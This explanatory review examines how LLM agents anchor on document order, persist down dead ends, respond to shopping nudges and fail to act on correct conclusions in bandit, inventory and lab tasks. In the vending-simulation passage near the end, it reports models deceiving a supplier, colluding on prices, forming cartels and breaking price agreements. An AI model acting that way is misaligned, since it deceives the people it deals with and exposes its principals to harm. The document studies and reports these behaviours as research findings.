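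Fable 5's effect of 9.6 is unreliable because the model often returned an empty answer. Depending on what those answers would have been, the effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5. GLM-5's effect is small partly because the model declined to choose a name in 89% of its runs.

### Why the passive control shows almost nothing

Xiao and Yu tentatively conclude that the order of evidence affects answers more when an agent has to search for that evidence. Order clearly affected the search agents. But the passive control also gives the model a reason to prefer the right answer, so comparing the two doesn't show that searching causes the difference.

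An agent that searches once and opens both named documents has used all three calls, and the evidence is tied. In the Stellenbrook example, nothing marks Ashdown, the correct name, as the better answer. If anything, the wrong name has the more official source, since it comes from the symposium's own bulletin and Ashdown comes from a document of recollections. In the passive control, the model can count three documents against two.

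GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have used document order as a tie-break between the two documents. In the 200 runs where the wrong document came first, it opened the right one 193 times and still gave the wrong name in 69% of those. Averaged over the two orders, it was wrong in about 45% of runs, close to the rate for a coin toss. Favoring the first document therefore reduced its overall accuracy only slightly, but it would let anyone who controls the ranking influence the answer.

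Opus 5 made a different mistake, which was often not opening the right document, the second one on the page. It left that document unopened in 142 of 200 runs and gave the wrong name in 43% of those. It never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs in which it opened the document. A scaffold that required the agent to open both documents might therefore help Opus 5, but it would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

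The passive result is also limited by a floor effect: with all the evidence in view, models almost never gave the wrong name in either order, so the order could hardly change how often they did. It may still have affected how often they gave the correct name. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 125 of 200 passive runs with a wrong document first and in 141 with a right one first, and declined to choose in nearly all the others. GLM-5's correct answers rose from 60 to 73 when a right document came first. These differences could be due to chance, but they make "no anchoring in the static form" too strong a conclusion.

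A fairer static version would put only the documents the agent had seen into one prompt, in the same order. The effects also varied with the search rules. Across three earlier analyses that used different call limits or built the first page differently, Opus 5's effect ranged from 7.0 to 36.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 9.3 to 28.0, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

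### Ten steps down a dead end

To study sunk costs, Xiao and Yu used questions that need a chain of four documents. One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The productive route leads through the curator's delegation to Dagny Hollman and her company, Cobalt Laboratories. Another route, through the organising committee, leads to an unrelated company.

Before the agent started, the researchers added up to ten fake searches along the wrong route to its context, written as if the agent had made them. The agent then had 12 calls of its own, however many fake searches it was given. A run counted as a switch if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the productive route.

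To control for context length, another condition used ten searches for irrelevant documents, nearly identical in length and format. Xiao and Yu split the total effect into two parts:

p_none − p_dead end = (p_none − p_neutral) + (p_neutral − p_dead end)

Each *p* is the share of runs with a switch after no history, the neutral history or the dead-end history. The first part, which they call "generic load", is the effect of having any long history. The second part, shown in the last column of the table, is the effect of the dead end itself.

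Generic load, the drop in switching when a neutral history is added, was zero in every model tested except Qwen3-Next. Opus 5 switched direction in all its runs with no history or a neutral one, and in 85% after a dead end, so the dead end reduced its switching by 15.0 percentage points. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and only 23.5% with the dead end. Most of the other models switched nearly every time after the dead end. These percentages measure changes of direction rather than correct answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the anchoring effects.

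This is probably not the sunk-cost error. If the agents were reluctant to waste their own effort, they should switch more readily when the work was someone else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by describing identical notes as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, and found no reliable difference in any model. Unlike the neutral history, the dead-end history also contained names and leads that looked relevant to the question. An agent may have followed those leads because they seemed promising, or simply continued the pattern of searches in its context, without any concern for effort already spent.

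In a further test without fake histories, the search tool steered the agent's own first five searches towards the dead end. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both switched away from it in about 85% of the runs that reached an ordinary search after that. Nearly every Opus 5 run reached one, but only 58.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol runs did. Because many runs ended early and there was no neutral version, this test can't separate persistence from stopping too soon.

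Xiao and Yu tested added instructions as a remedy for confirmation bias, but tested no remedy for anchoring or sunk costs. The results varied widely. When a user had suggested a wrong answer, an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 40.0 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5.

### High opening prices

Price negotiations can test anchoring with an actual number, the seller's opening price. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 161 classified ads and had one model sell an item to another, each with a target price. In some negotiations the seller was instructed to open above its target, and in some of those the buyer was warned about this tactic.

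In one pair of negotiations between two copies of GPT-4o, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. Without special instructions, the seller opened at $2,550 and they agreed on $2,150. When instructed to use anchoring, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450.

To compare different items, Takenami and colleagues calculated the buyer's utility at the agreed price *p*:

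u = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_target)

They set the buyer's maximum, p_max, below the seller's target by 30% of the gap between the two targets. The gap for the apartment is $1,020, so p_max is $2,550 − $306 = $2,244. A price of $2,150 gives the buyer a utility of 94/714, or 0.13, and $2,450 gives −206/714, or −0.29. A utility of 1 would mean the buyer paid its target price, and a negative utility means it paid more than its maximum. The models never saw these maximums, so a negative utility doesn't mean a buyer broke its instructions.

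| Buyer | Ordinary opening | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The first two buyers faced GPT-4o as the seller, and the other two faced Qwen2.5. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 from a high opening price, and lost nothing when it was warned. This supports Takenami and colleagues' conclusion that longer reasoning reduces anchoring. The results for OpenAI's o1 fit that conclusion less well. It got better prices than GPT-4o throughout, but without a warning it lost just as much from a high opening price (0.40, against 0.38 for GPT-4o). Reasoning helped o1 resist a high opening price only when it was warned about the tactic.

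Distorted judgement by the buyer may not explain all of these losses. A seller that starts higher and makes its usual concessions will finish higher, even against a buyer that ignores the opening price. A scripted seller with a fixed minimum price would separate the two causes. The same doubt applies to *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), where higher opening prices also led to higher final prices for agents in a ReAct scaffold, and buyers paid less when they made the first offer.

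Training can change how an agent responds to early offers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller faced three buyers who all opened between $9.00 and $10.50. In one run, an untrained agent bargained only with the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never learned that another could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning on the outcomes of negotiations, the agent used its first three turns to quote each buyer the list price, then concentrated on the one whose bid rose most. It captured 84.7% of the available surplus in its example run, compared with 1.5% for the untrained agent. In this case, the agent improved by searching better rather than by learning to resist the influence of the opening bids.

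### Two products in an online shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive of the controlled shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, putting 17 models through more than 80,000 purchases in a copy of a web shop. Each agent started with two similar products open in separate browser tabs. It could click, scroll and change tabs, and wrote out its reasoning and a short memory before each action. The run ended when the agent put a product in the cart or had taken ten actions.

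In two-thirds of the runs, software between the shop and the agent added a line of text, or "nudge", to the first or the second product. In the rest, it left the pages unchanged. The ten nudges included a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, a claim that the product was a best seller, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". None was a crossed-out higher price, the usual anchor in shops, so the experiment is mainly about order and persuasion.

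Cherep and colleagues also ran versions in which the paired products had equal ratings, or equal ratings and equal prices. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between products in the original pairs. The table shows by how many percentage points each feature changed the probability of choosing a product.

| Chooser | Seen first | Seen first, equal rating and price | Higher rating | Nudge | Nudge, equal rating and price |
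|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −5.1 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | −4.1 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 | 48.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | not tested | 5.0 | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of anything else. Most of the other models preferred the second when ratings and prices were equal, which is the opposite of anchoring on the first option. They may favor the second product because its page is already open when they finish comparing, so they can buy it without switching tabs.

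Order and nudges affected the agents' choices most when the products were otherwise equal, much as order decided GPT-5.6 Sol's answers when the documents were tied. Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased because the agents reacted to nearly everything more than people did. But preferring a higher rating is hardly an error when the user has expressed no preference. An expert recommendation is also evidence of quality, and a free second product is worth money. The large effect of order in models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to defend, though the user loses little when the two products are equally good.

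In six of the models, adding one line to tell the agent that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the nudges. When the line instead said that the user values them, the agents followed the nudge almost every time, with little regard for price or rating.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models a page with eight products in two rows and randomised the positions. Their statistical model implies that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times (e^1.224) as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a page. Each model chose from a single screenshot, so this is nearly a static task,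 and order effects don't require a long search.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents ordered meals or building work from other agents, agents favored the first offer they received much more strongly than businesses near the top of a search list. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for businesses near the top. Across all the models tested, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, often without waiting for a second. Taking the first acceptable offer saves time and is sensible if later ones are unlikely to be better, but it becomes costly when prices vary. A scaffold could prevent it by holding back all offers until several have arrived.

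### When an early figure carries information

Whether an agent should follow an early figure depends on where the figure came from. A seller's asking price is usually evidence of what the seller will accept, and a good search engine puts more relevant documents first. An agent can reasonably give some weight to either, unless it knows that the price is a bluff or the order is random. The negotiation experiment warned agents about the asking price, but Xiao and Yu's agents had no way of knowing that the order of their results was arbitrary.

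One way to isolate the error is to change the presentation while keeping the information the same. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) did this with static choices between two matched products. The descriptions stated the same fact in different words, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" for the first product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" for the second. The researchers then raised the price of the first product until models chose it only half the time. If a $100 coffee machine with the favourable wording is still chosen half the time at $115, the wording is worth 15% of the price. This reframing produced one of the largest premiums in the audit, even though it gave the models no reason to pay more.

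Measuring the premium also reveals differences that counting choices would miss. At equal prices, products with any of six kinds of added text were chosen at least 95% of the time, but the premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The effect of order can be even harder to detect, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each product exactly half the time when positions are balanced, and so appear indifferent on average. Buecheler and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models because position largely determined its choices.

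## Acting on a correct conclusion in slot-machine choices and stock ordering

A model can reach a correct conclusion and then fail to act on it, which is called the knowing-doing gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure its blocks several times and then measured each one once. This differs from the error of a buyer who pays more because of a high opening price, since that buyer has misjudged the deal. A static test usually scores only the conclusion, so a model with this gap could pass the test and still fail as an agent.

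Researchers use the term for two problems. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the first, in which a model writes down a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. Running the algorithm in an external interpreter avoids those mistakes. In the second, the model finishes the calculation and then chooses an action that contradicts the result. An interpreter helps with this only if the program also chooses the action.

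### Buttons with unknown rewards

Bandit problems are a simple way to study such choices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with different average payouts and can learn these payouts only by playing. Trying a new machine means giving up a turn on the best one found so far, but a player who settles too early may never find the best machine.

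The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule balances the two by giving each machine *i* a score:

UCB_i = m_i + √(2 ln *t* / N_i)

Here m_i is the machine's average payout so far, N_i is the number of times the player has used it, and t is the total number of plays. The player always picks the machine with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about a machine. For an untried machine, N_i is zero and the bonus is infinite, so the player tries every machine once before repeating any.

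Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of open-weight models with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. The slot machines were coloured buttons, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. In one experiment, they told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them.

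In the example they print, the model had pressed blue four times, for an average of 0.49, and green seven times, for an average of 0.79. It had not tried the other buttons. With *t* = 11, the scores are:

- Blue: 0.49 + √(2 ln 11 / 4) ≈ 1.58
- Green: 0.79 + √(2 ln 11 / 7) ≈ 1.62
- Each untried button: infinite

The rule therefore requires pressing an untried button. Gemma miscalculated the scores for blue and green as 1.17 and 1.47, but it correctly wrote that the other buttons' scores were infinite. It then named green as the button with the highest score and pressed it, explaining that green's score was high enough to justify another try.

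### Right scores, wrong button

Schmied and colleagues ran this experiment on 64 sets of buttons. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if its scores put the right button first, even if the numbers were slightly off. By this standard, 87% of the rationales were correct. When the reasoning was correct, the model made the optimal choice 21% of the time and a "greedy" one 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy share.)

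The optimal choice is the button with the highest score. The greedy choice is the button with the highest score among those the model has already tried. A button that is both counts as optimal, so a choice can be greedy only while some button is untried. The 58% is therefore one repeated mistake, pressing a familiar button when the rule requires a new one. In those cases, the reasoning counted as correct as long as the model gave untried buttons the highest score. The experiment is strong evidence that Gemma 2 avoids new buttons, but weaker evidence that it is generally unable to act on what it knows.

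In the printed example, the model's written conclusion was also wrong, because it ranked green above buttons it had just scored as infinite. The model made the error when it drew a conclusion from the scores, and it then acted on that conclusion. If this is typical, a static question that gave the scores and asked which button to press might well have revealed the same weakness.

Exploring less does not always reduce reward. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the two larger models lost less reward than the UCB rule did, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short runs. The greedy choices in the main experiment were still errors, because the prompt told the model to follow the rule.

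### Getting models to try something new

When the prompt didn't mention the UCB rule, the models explored little. With ten buttons and a chain of thought, the two larger models tried 6.5 buttons on average and the smallest tried four, and they rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. The 27-billion-parameter model explored more when the options were numbers instead of coloured buttons, trying almost 90% of them.

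Schmied and colleagues' simplest and most effective aid was making the agent press every button once at the start. With this aid, the largest model did almost as well as the UCB rule. It could evidently compare the buttons once it had a result for each, so its main weakness was in collecting those results. Similarly, in the block experiments, models estimated heights better when the prompts asked for one block at a time.

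Reinforcement learning also helped when Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on their own reasoning, rewarding reasoning that led to higher payouts. After training, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and both models lost less reward. Adding a bonus for each new button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Chain of thought remained essential, because the smallest model trained without it barely matched the untrained model that used it. Training on examples of the UCB rule's choices worked best and brought the smallest model close to the rule's results.

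Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. They found that it increased exploration, but the training gains come from the two smaller models, while the comparison of rationales with actions comes from the 27-billion-parameter model, which was not trained with reinforcement learning. More exploration should reduce this gap, but it doesn't directly measure how often the trained models follow their own reasoning.

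Small models show a similar pattern when they search documents. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that correctly conclude that an answer is in another section of a scientific paper but then repeat the same search. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to draft a plan before acting, and the agents then needed fewer steps without losing accuracy.

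When the decision is simple, reasoning before acting can nearly close the gap between what a model concludes and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether a model correctly judges that a task needs an external tool, and whether it then calls one. Its measure is the share of tasks with a correct judgement and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgement and a correct action. On a set of tasks that all required tools, this difference was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. The judgement was easy because a model that always answered "yes" would have been right every time.

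The gap persists in 2026 models. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their final decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. The rate was highest for Qwen 3.6-Plus and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these cases may not be real gaps, because a model can mention an option without having concluded that it is best. Gemini's rate was low because it committed to a decision more readily, and that decision was often wrong, so a low rate is not necessarily a good sign.

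### Beliefs read from a model's internal activity

A model may also work something out without writing it down. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for these unwritten beliefs in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. The models played games with hidden information: a repeated two-player game, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

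In the repeated game, both players choose A or B at the same time, and the opponent chooses A with a fixed but hidden probability. Sobotka and colleagues recorded each model's activations just before it chose, and trained a linear probe to predict that probability from the activations. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it has little capacity to solve the problem by itself. They also asked the models to state their estimates in words. Across the three games, the probes were more accurate than the stated estimates for four of the five hidden facts.

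A player with such an estimate can calculate the best response. Suppose the opponent chooses A 70% of the time, and the player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Player chooses B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Choosing A gives an average of 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32 points, and choosing B gives 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21, so the best response is B.

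In about 95% of games, the best response to the probe's estimate had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. This figure exaggerates the problem because it counts any possible improvement, however small, so it would include even a model that chose the right action with 90% probability. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play.

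Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the beliefs influenced the actions by altering the model's activations to push it towards a different belief about its opponent. They checked whether its choices moved closer to those it makes when that belief is true. This happened in around 70% of trials in the repeated game, against 50% by chance, but in only about half for gpt-oss-20B in the poker game. The rate was also near chance in The Chameleon, though the method for finding the belief was cruder there.

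The models may hold accurate beliefs but use them badly, or their choices may depend on other information that the probe does not capture. Sobotka and colleagues reply that a model that leaves accurate information unused has a gap either way. But another result suggests that good play doesn't always need the belief they measured. In one version of the game, the model had to infer from payoff tables alone which of two types of opponent it faced. The probes were least accurate in this version, yet Llama 3.1 70B made its best choices there, picking the best response 94% of the time.

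The game's prompt also made reasoning harder by requiring a single letter with no explanation. Llama was biased towards the letter A. It often chose A with more than 90% probability when A was the best response, but was much less reliable when the best response was B. Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

Newer models did better. Researchers can't read the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, so Sobotka and colleagues used its stated beliefs instead. The best response to those beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, were mostly free of the bias towards particular letters.

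### Twenty-six weeks of stock orders

Button-choice tasks and two-player games are small enough for a program to calculate the best choice. In a realistic business task, a high cost could mean that the agent misread the situation or that it read it correctly but responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation built to separate these two failures.

The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks through the Suez Canal. Air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, with a limit of 20 units a week. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. An agent that spots trouble early can therefore limit the added cost, but one that spots it late has to pay for air freight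 or run out of stock.

Six hidden conditions affect these costs. Each changes at random from week to week, and the agent sees only imperfect signs of it.

| Hidden condition | What can go wrong | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A short promotion, a seasonal rise or a lasting decline | Noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Supplier | The cheapest supplier stops delivering or fails for good | A scorecard that is one level too favourable |
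| Freight prices | Rates rise to about four times the normal level | A noisy price index |
| Port | Congestion or a customs hold delays every arrival | Waiting times for ships |
| Quality | About 6% of units are defective | Noisy inspection results |
| Suez Canal | The canal closes | Ship counts, which look the same in the first week of a closure and in a false alarm |

Besides ordering, the agent can fly in units, lock in the current freight rate for several weeks, pay for a batch inspection, or buy a report on the canal or the supplier. It must write a rationale for each week's order before the simulation will advance. A second model, GPT-5 mini, reads only this rationale and records which conditions the rationale describes as a current problem.

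Deb and Krishnan compare each run with two programs. The simpler one ignores all the warning signs and orders enough each week to bring its stock, including units in transit, up to about 93 units. That covers four weeks of normal demand plus a safety margin.

The stronger program gets the same weekly information as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state, simulates about 200 possible futures, and chooses the action that is cheapest on average. Deb and Krishnan call this a fair reference, because programs in earlier benchmarks could read facts that the agent never saw. They use the two programs' costs to calculate a skill score:

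skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference)

C is the total cost of a run. The score is 0 for an agent that does no better than the simple program and 1 for an agent that matches the reference. In one run, the simple program spent $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26, so it saved about a quarter as much as the reference did.

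Each model played the same 50 scenarios in July 2026. The agent's actions can't affect the hidden conditions, so all four models and both programs faced identical events.

| Model | Problems detected | Skill, mean (median) | Scenarios won against the simple program | Weeks out of stock, problem named | Weeks out of stock, problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 (0.65) | 42 | 26% | 14% |
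| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 (0.45) | 40 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 (−0.08) | 21 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 (0.15) | 28 | 26% | 11% |

Each of the four models detected 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began. The models would probably have scored about equally on a static test of identifying what was wrong each week. But their skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of them did worse on average than a program that ignored every warning. DeepSeek beat that program in more than half of the scenarios, so its low average is partly due to some very expensive runs.

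### Doing too little and paying too much

The runs went wrong in two opposite ways. In the scenario where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 while demand was rising. The model identified the trouble in week 16 and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, even though they were stuck behind the congestion it had described. It ended four consecutive weeks with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week.

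A sea order placed in week 22 could not have arrived before week 25, so earlier decisions caused most of the damage. The reference program had kept placing modest orders throughout the congestion, and these arrived as the congestion cleared.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in units, and ordered another 80 when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. It correctly noted when the canal reopened, but it was still paying for these measures. Its skill in that scenario was −1.45.

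A model can make both kinds of mistake. In the nine scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple program, it spent more on air freight than the entire difference in cost between the two. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the model was mostly overpaying to solve real problems.

Deb and Krishnan say that GPT-5.4 had the opposite fault and used too few of the available protections. For example, it ordered no inspections in 63% of the scenarios with quality problems. But given the task's prices, this often seems sensible. In a batch of 20 units with 6% defective, about 1.2 units are bad. Each costs $15 to rework and at most $20 in lost sales, so together they cost at most $42. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units, which saves at most $29. GPT-5.4 also had the best overall score, so naming a problem and doing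 nothing about it may sometimes have been the right decision.

### How much of the loss is a failure to act?

Deb and Krishnan also report how often a model ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem. In the scenarios with long port congestion, this happened in 34% to 43% of such weeks. Every model ran out more often in weeks when it named the problem than in weeks when it missed it, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout. Even a perfect response might not have prevented some of these stockouts, so the percentages don't measure how often models fail to act on what they know. It would be better to compare them with how often the reference program ran out in the same weeks.

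This doesn't affect the skill score, which depends only on cost. A more serious problem with the score is that the reference program uses the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words. For example, port congestion has an 85% chance of continuing each week, up to a maximum of eight weeks. Claude Sonnet 5 had no access to these figures when it decided to wait. It had named the right problem, but it may have misjudged how long the problem would last, which would be a mistaken belief rather than a failure to act on a correct one.

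The detection score can't rule this out, because it measures only whether the model named the problem and doesn't penalize false alarms. A model that reported all six conditions as problems every week would score 100%, then waste money protecting itself against problems that didn't exist. The air orders suggest that this was not Claude Sonnet 5's main fault. For Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the evidence of overreaction comes from reading individual runs, not a breakdown of their costs.

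The models' lack of exact probabilities doesn't fully explain their results. The simple program had none of this information about disruptions either, and it still beat Grok 4.5 in 29 of 50 scenarios. The four models also had the same instructions, so differences in starting information can't explain the 0.85-point range between them. The models clearly differ in something that happens between naming a problem and choosing an order. It could be their judgement about how long problems last, their arithmetic about costs, or a failure to follow through, and only the last is a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense.

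Giving the models the reference program's probabilities in the prompt would help to separate these explanations, as would asking them to forecast how long each problem will last. If an agent forecast eight weeks of congestion and still stopped ordering, a misjudged duration could not explain its decision.

The written rationale may also not be the real reason for an order. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using gpt-oss-20B in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the text contained a clear commitment to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

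Some of the later reasoning may therefore justify a choice that the model has already made. Earlier reasoning can still affect the choice, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Okcu and colleagues also estimated how far the chosen move fell short of the best one, given the model's apparent beliefs and preferences. Reasoning reduced this shortfall from 0.467 to 0.268. The estimate is rough because they inferred the preferences from the model's own moves, and the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25%.

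If the same thing happens in STOCKTAKE, an agent might choose an order before describing the port congestion. The diagnosis would still show that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it used the diagnosis to choose the order. Deb and Krishnan treat the rationale as a lower bound on what the model knows, because a model may notice things it doesn't write down.

### A simulated year of vending machines

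Newer models have been tested in longer business simulations, but these don't measure beliefs separately from actions. The best known is Vending-Bench, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending machine. Agents in the original version lost coherence over about two thousand messages, and Deb and Krishnan note that running out of context was not the cause. According to Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent in the current version spends a simulated year managing things such as stock, prices, supplier negotiations and daily fees, and some suppliers try to exploit it. The main score is the average of five runs.

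Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. In 2025, two AI agents ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. According to Futurism, they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in Vending-Bench 2. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the kiosk had real customers and the benchmark is a simulation.

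In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. This apparent mismatch between words and actions isn't necessarily a knowing-doing gap, because a seller can profit by persuading rivals to keep prices high and then undercutting them.

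A high balance can also come from conduct that a real business owner would not want. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

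## Laboratory agents and the evidence they collect

In STOCKTAKE, new evidence arrived every week whatever the agent did. A laboratory scientist has to produce evidence by choosing experiments, then work out what each result means. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents do this in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. In structured tool calling, the model sends commands through a separate channel that its developer provides for tools, instead of writing them into its text.

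Four of the fields, including molecular simulation, mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying the ions in a solution, working out the structure of a molecule, and finding the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule, falls in between.

### Identifying the ions in a solution

In the ion task, the agent gets a limited volume of a solution and has to list the positive ions in it. It can look up the possible ions and their typical colours, add reagents, filter out solids, measure acidity and hold a sample in a flame. A program calculates each result from thermodynamic data. A flame test uses up 1 ml of the sample, so the agent can't test everything.

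Suppose the solution contains silver and copper, and the candidates also include lead and mercury. A careful run might go like this:

1. The agent adds hydrochloric acid to part of the sample (a test). A white solid forms (evidence).
2. Silver, lead and mercury(I) can all produce a white solid this way. The agent guesses lead (a hypothesis).
3. It filters out the solid and adds ammonia (a test). Lead chloride would stay white and mercury(I) chloride would turn black, but this solid dissolves (evidence).
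4. Only silver chloride dissolves in ammonia, so the agent replaces lead with silver (an update).
5. The remaining liquid is pale blue, which suggests copper (a hypothesis). Ammonia turns it deep blue (a test and evidence), as copper would.
6. The agent submits silver and copper (a commitment).

An agent would have submitted lead and copper if it had skipped the third step, or if it had seen the solid dissolve but not connected this with its guess.

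With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right ions in 60% of runs with three to five candidates and in 28% of runs with 15 or more. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 16% to 2%, and GPT-4o fell from 6% to 0%.

The traces that Ríos-García and colleagues print come from other tasks. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding signal in the real spectrum came from three. Claude wrote that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester but later submitted the ester anyway, explaining that simulations can contain errors. In another run, it obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed structures one by one without using the list.

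A similar contradiction appears when models answer questions without tools. *DERELAB* (2026) tests how models revise conclusions as new information arrives. It reports that several models correctly said an update weakened a conclusion, but answered in the same turn that the conclusion still followed. It also found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type.

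### Labelling the traces

To count such failures, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of 626 ReAct traces. It first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment. It then linked them, for example from evidence to the judgement based on it, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns. Evidence counts as ignored if no link leads from it to a later step.

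The table gives the share of traces in which each pattern appeared.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
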